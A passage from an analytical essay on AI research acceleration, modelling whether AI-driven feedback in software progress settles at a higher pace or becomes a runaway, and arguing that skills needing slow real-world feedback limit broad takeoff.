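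The two-exponent model shows how quickly this last effect works. Suppose research effort was tripling every year, then doubled overnight and kept tripling. Software would improve twice as fast at first, but only 1.4 times as fast after six months and 1.2 times after a year. The speedup from a single jump in productivity therefore fades, so if AI really kept Anthropic's pace doubled for a year, AI's contribution must have kept growing.

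### What a doubled pace shows about *r* times *k*

The pace of progress can double even if *rk* is below 1. Suppose outside inputs keep growing and *rk* is 0.5. Each unit of progress leads to another half unit, which leads to a quarter, and the total approaches two units. When *rk* is below 1, feedback eventually multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − *rk*). If Anthropic's pace has settled at 1.9 times the old one, *rk* is about 0.47. Progress would then stay at the faster pace without accelerating further, and it would slow if the company stopped adding staff and chips.

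The same figure also fits a very different scenario, in which feedback began at full strength in October 2025 and outside research effort kept tripling every year. An average pace of 1.9 times the old one over the first year would then imply an *rk* of about 1.04. The pace would be 3.3 times the old one by October 2026 and about 13 times a year later. If AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, *rk* would be about 0.94, just below the threshold.

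Both calculations are simplified, but they show that we can't distinguish a settled gain from the start of a runaway using one year's average. Burtsev similarly concludes, in general terms, that progress can be fast without being self-amplifying, for example because a company has more chips, and that a self-amplifying process can start too slowly for anyone to notice. More frequent measurements would help, because over the coming year the pace would stay constant if the gain has settled but rise steeply if a runaway has begun.

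A rising pace could still be temporary. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot reaches only the lower branches, the harvest goes quickly until they are bare. Cunningham and colleagues similarly suggest that a part of model training that AI can't improve may become the bottleneck. The measured *rk* might be above 1 while AI works through the easy part, then fall well below 1.

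The evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. Faster progress on such tasks can speed up AI research, since much of that research consists of making measurable improvements to code. But OpenAI's agents still failed at many ordinary research tasks, and a system could get much better at optimising AI models without getting much better at anything else.

### Skills that need contact with the world

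Some sceptics argue that faster research cannot produce practical skill, because people acquire it only through slow contact with the world. A doctor learns which treatments work by seeing what happens to patients, and an investor learns from decisions that take years to pay off. On this view, an AI system that could redesign itself every week would still have to wait for the result of a five-year drug trial.

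Copies of an AI system can gather experience at the same time and share it. If a skill takes 10,000 hours of dealing with customers, a thousand copies could collect that experience in ten hours. A system can also learn more from each observation, as superforecasters do from the same news everyone else reads. Or it can use existing records, as GraphCast did with past weather.

Many AI copies gaining experience in parallel can finish the work sooner, but they still have to wait for results. If the consequences of each attempt take a year to appear, and each new attempt depends on what the last one taught, five rounds take at least five years however many copies take part. Simulation can replace some of these rounds where people understand the process well enough to model it. The results of the Fragile Families Challenge suggest that much of social life is not yet understood that well.

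The objection limits some parts of a takeoff much more than others. AI research takes place largely on computers, where a test may take hours or weeks, so progress in software could accelerate while medicine and politics continued at their usual pace. Cunningham and colleagues consider this kind of narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They add that it might not stay narrow, because faster AI research could produce methods for learning from much less experience. Such methods would reduce the number of slow lessons a system needs, but each remaining lesson would take as long as before.
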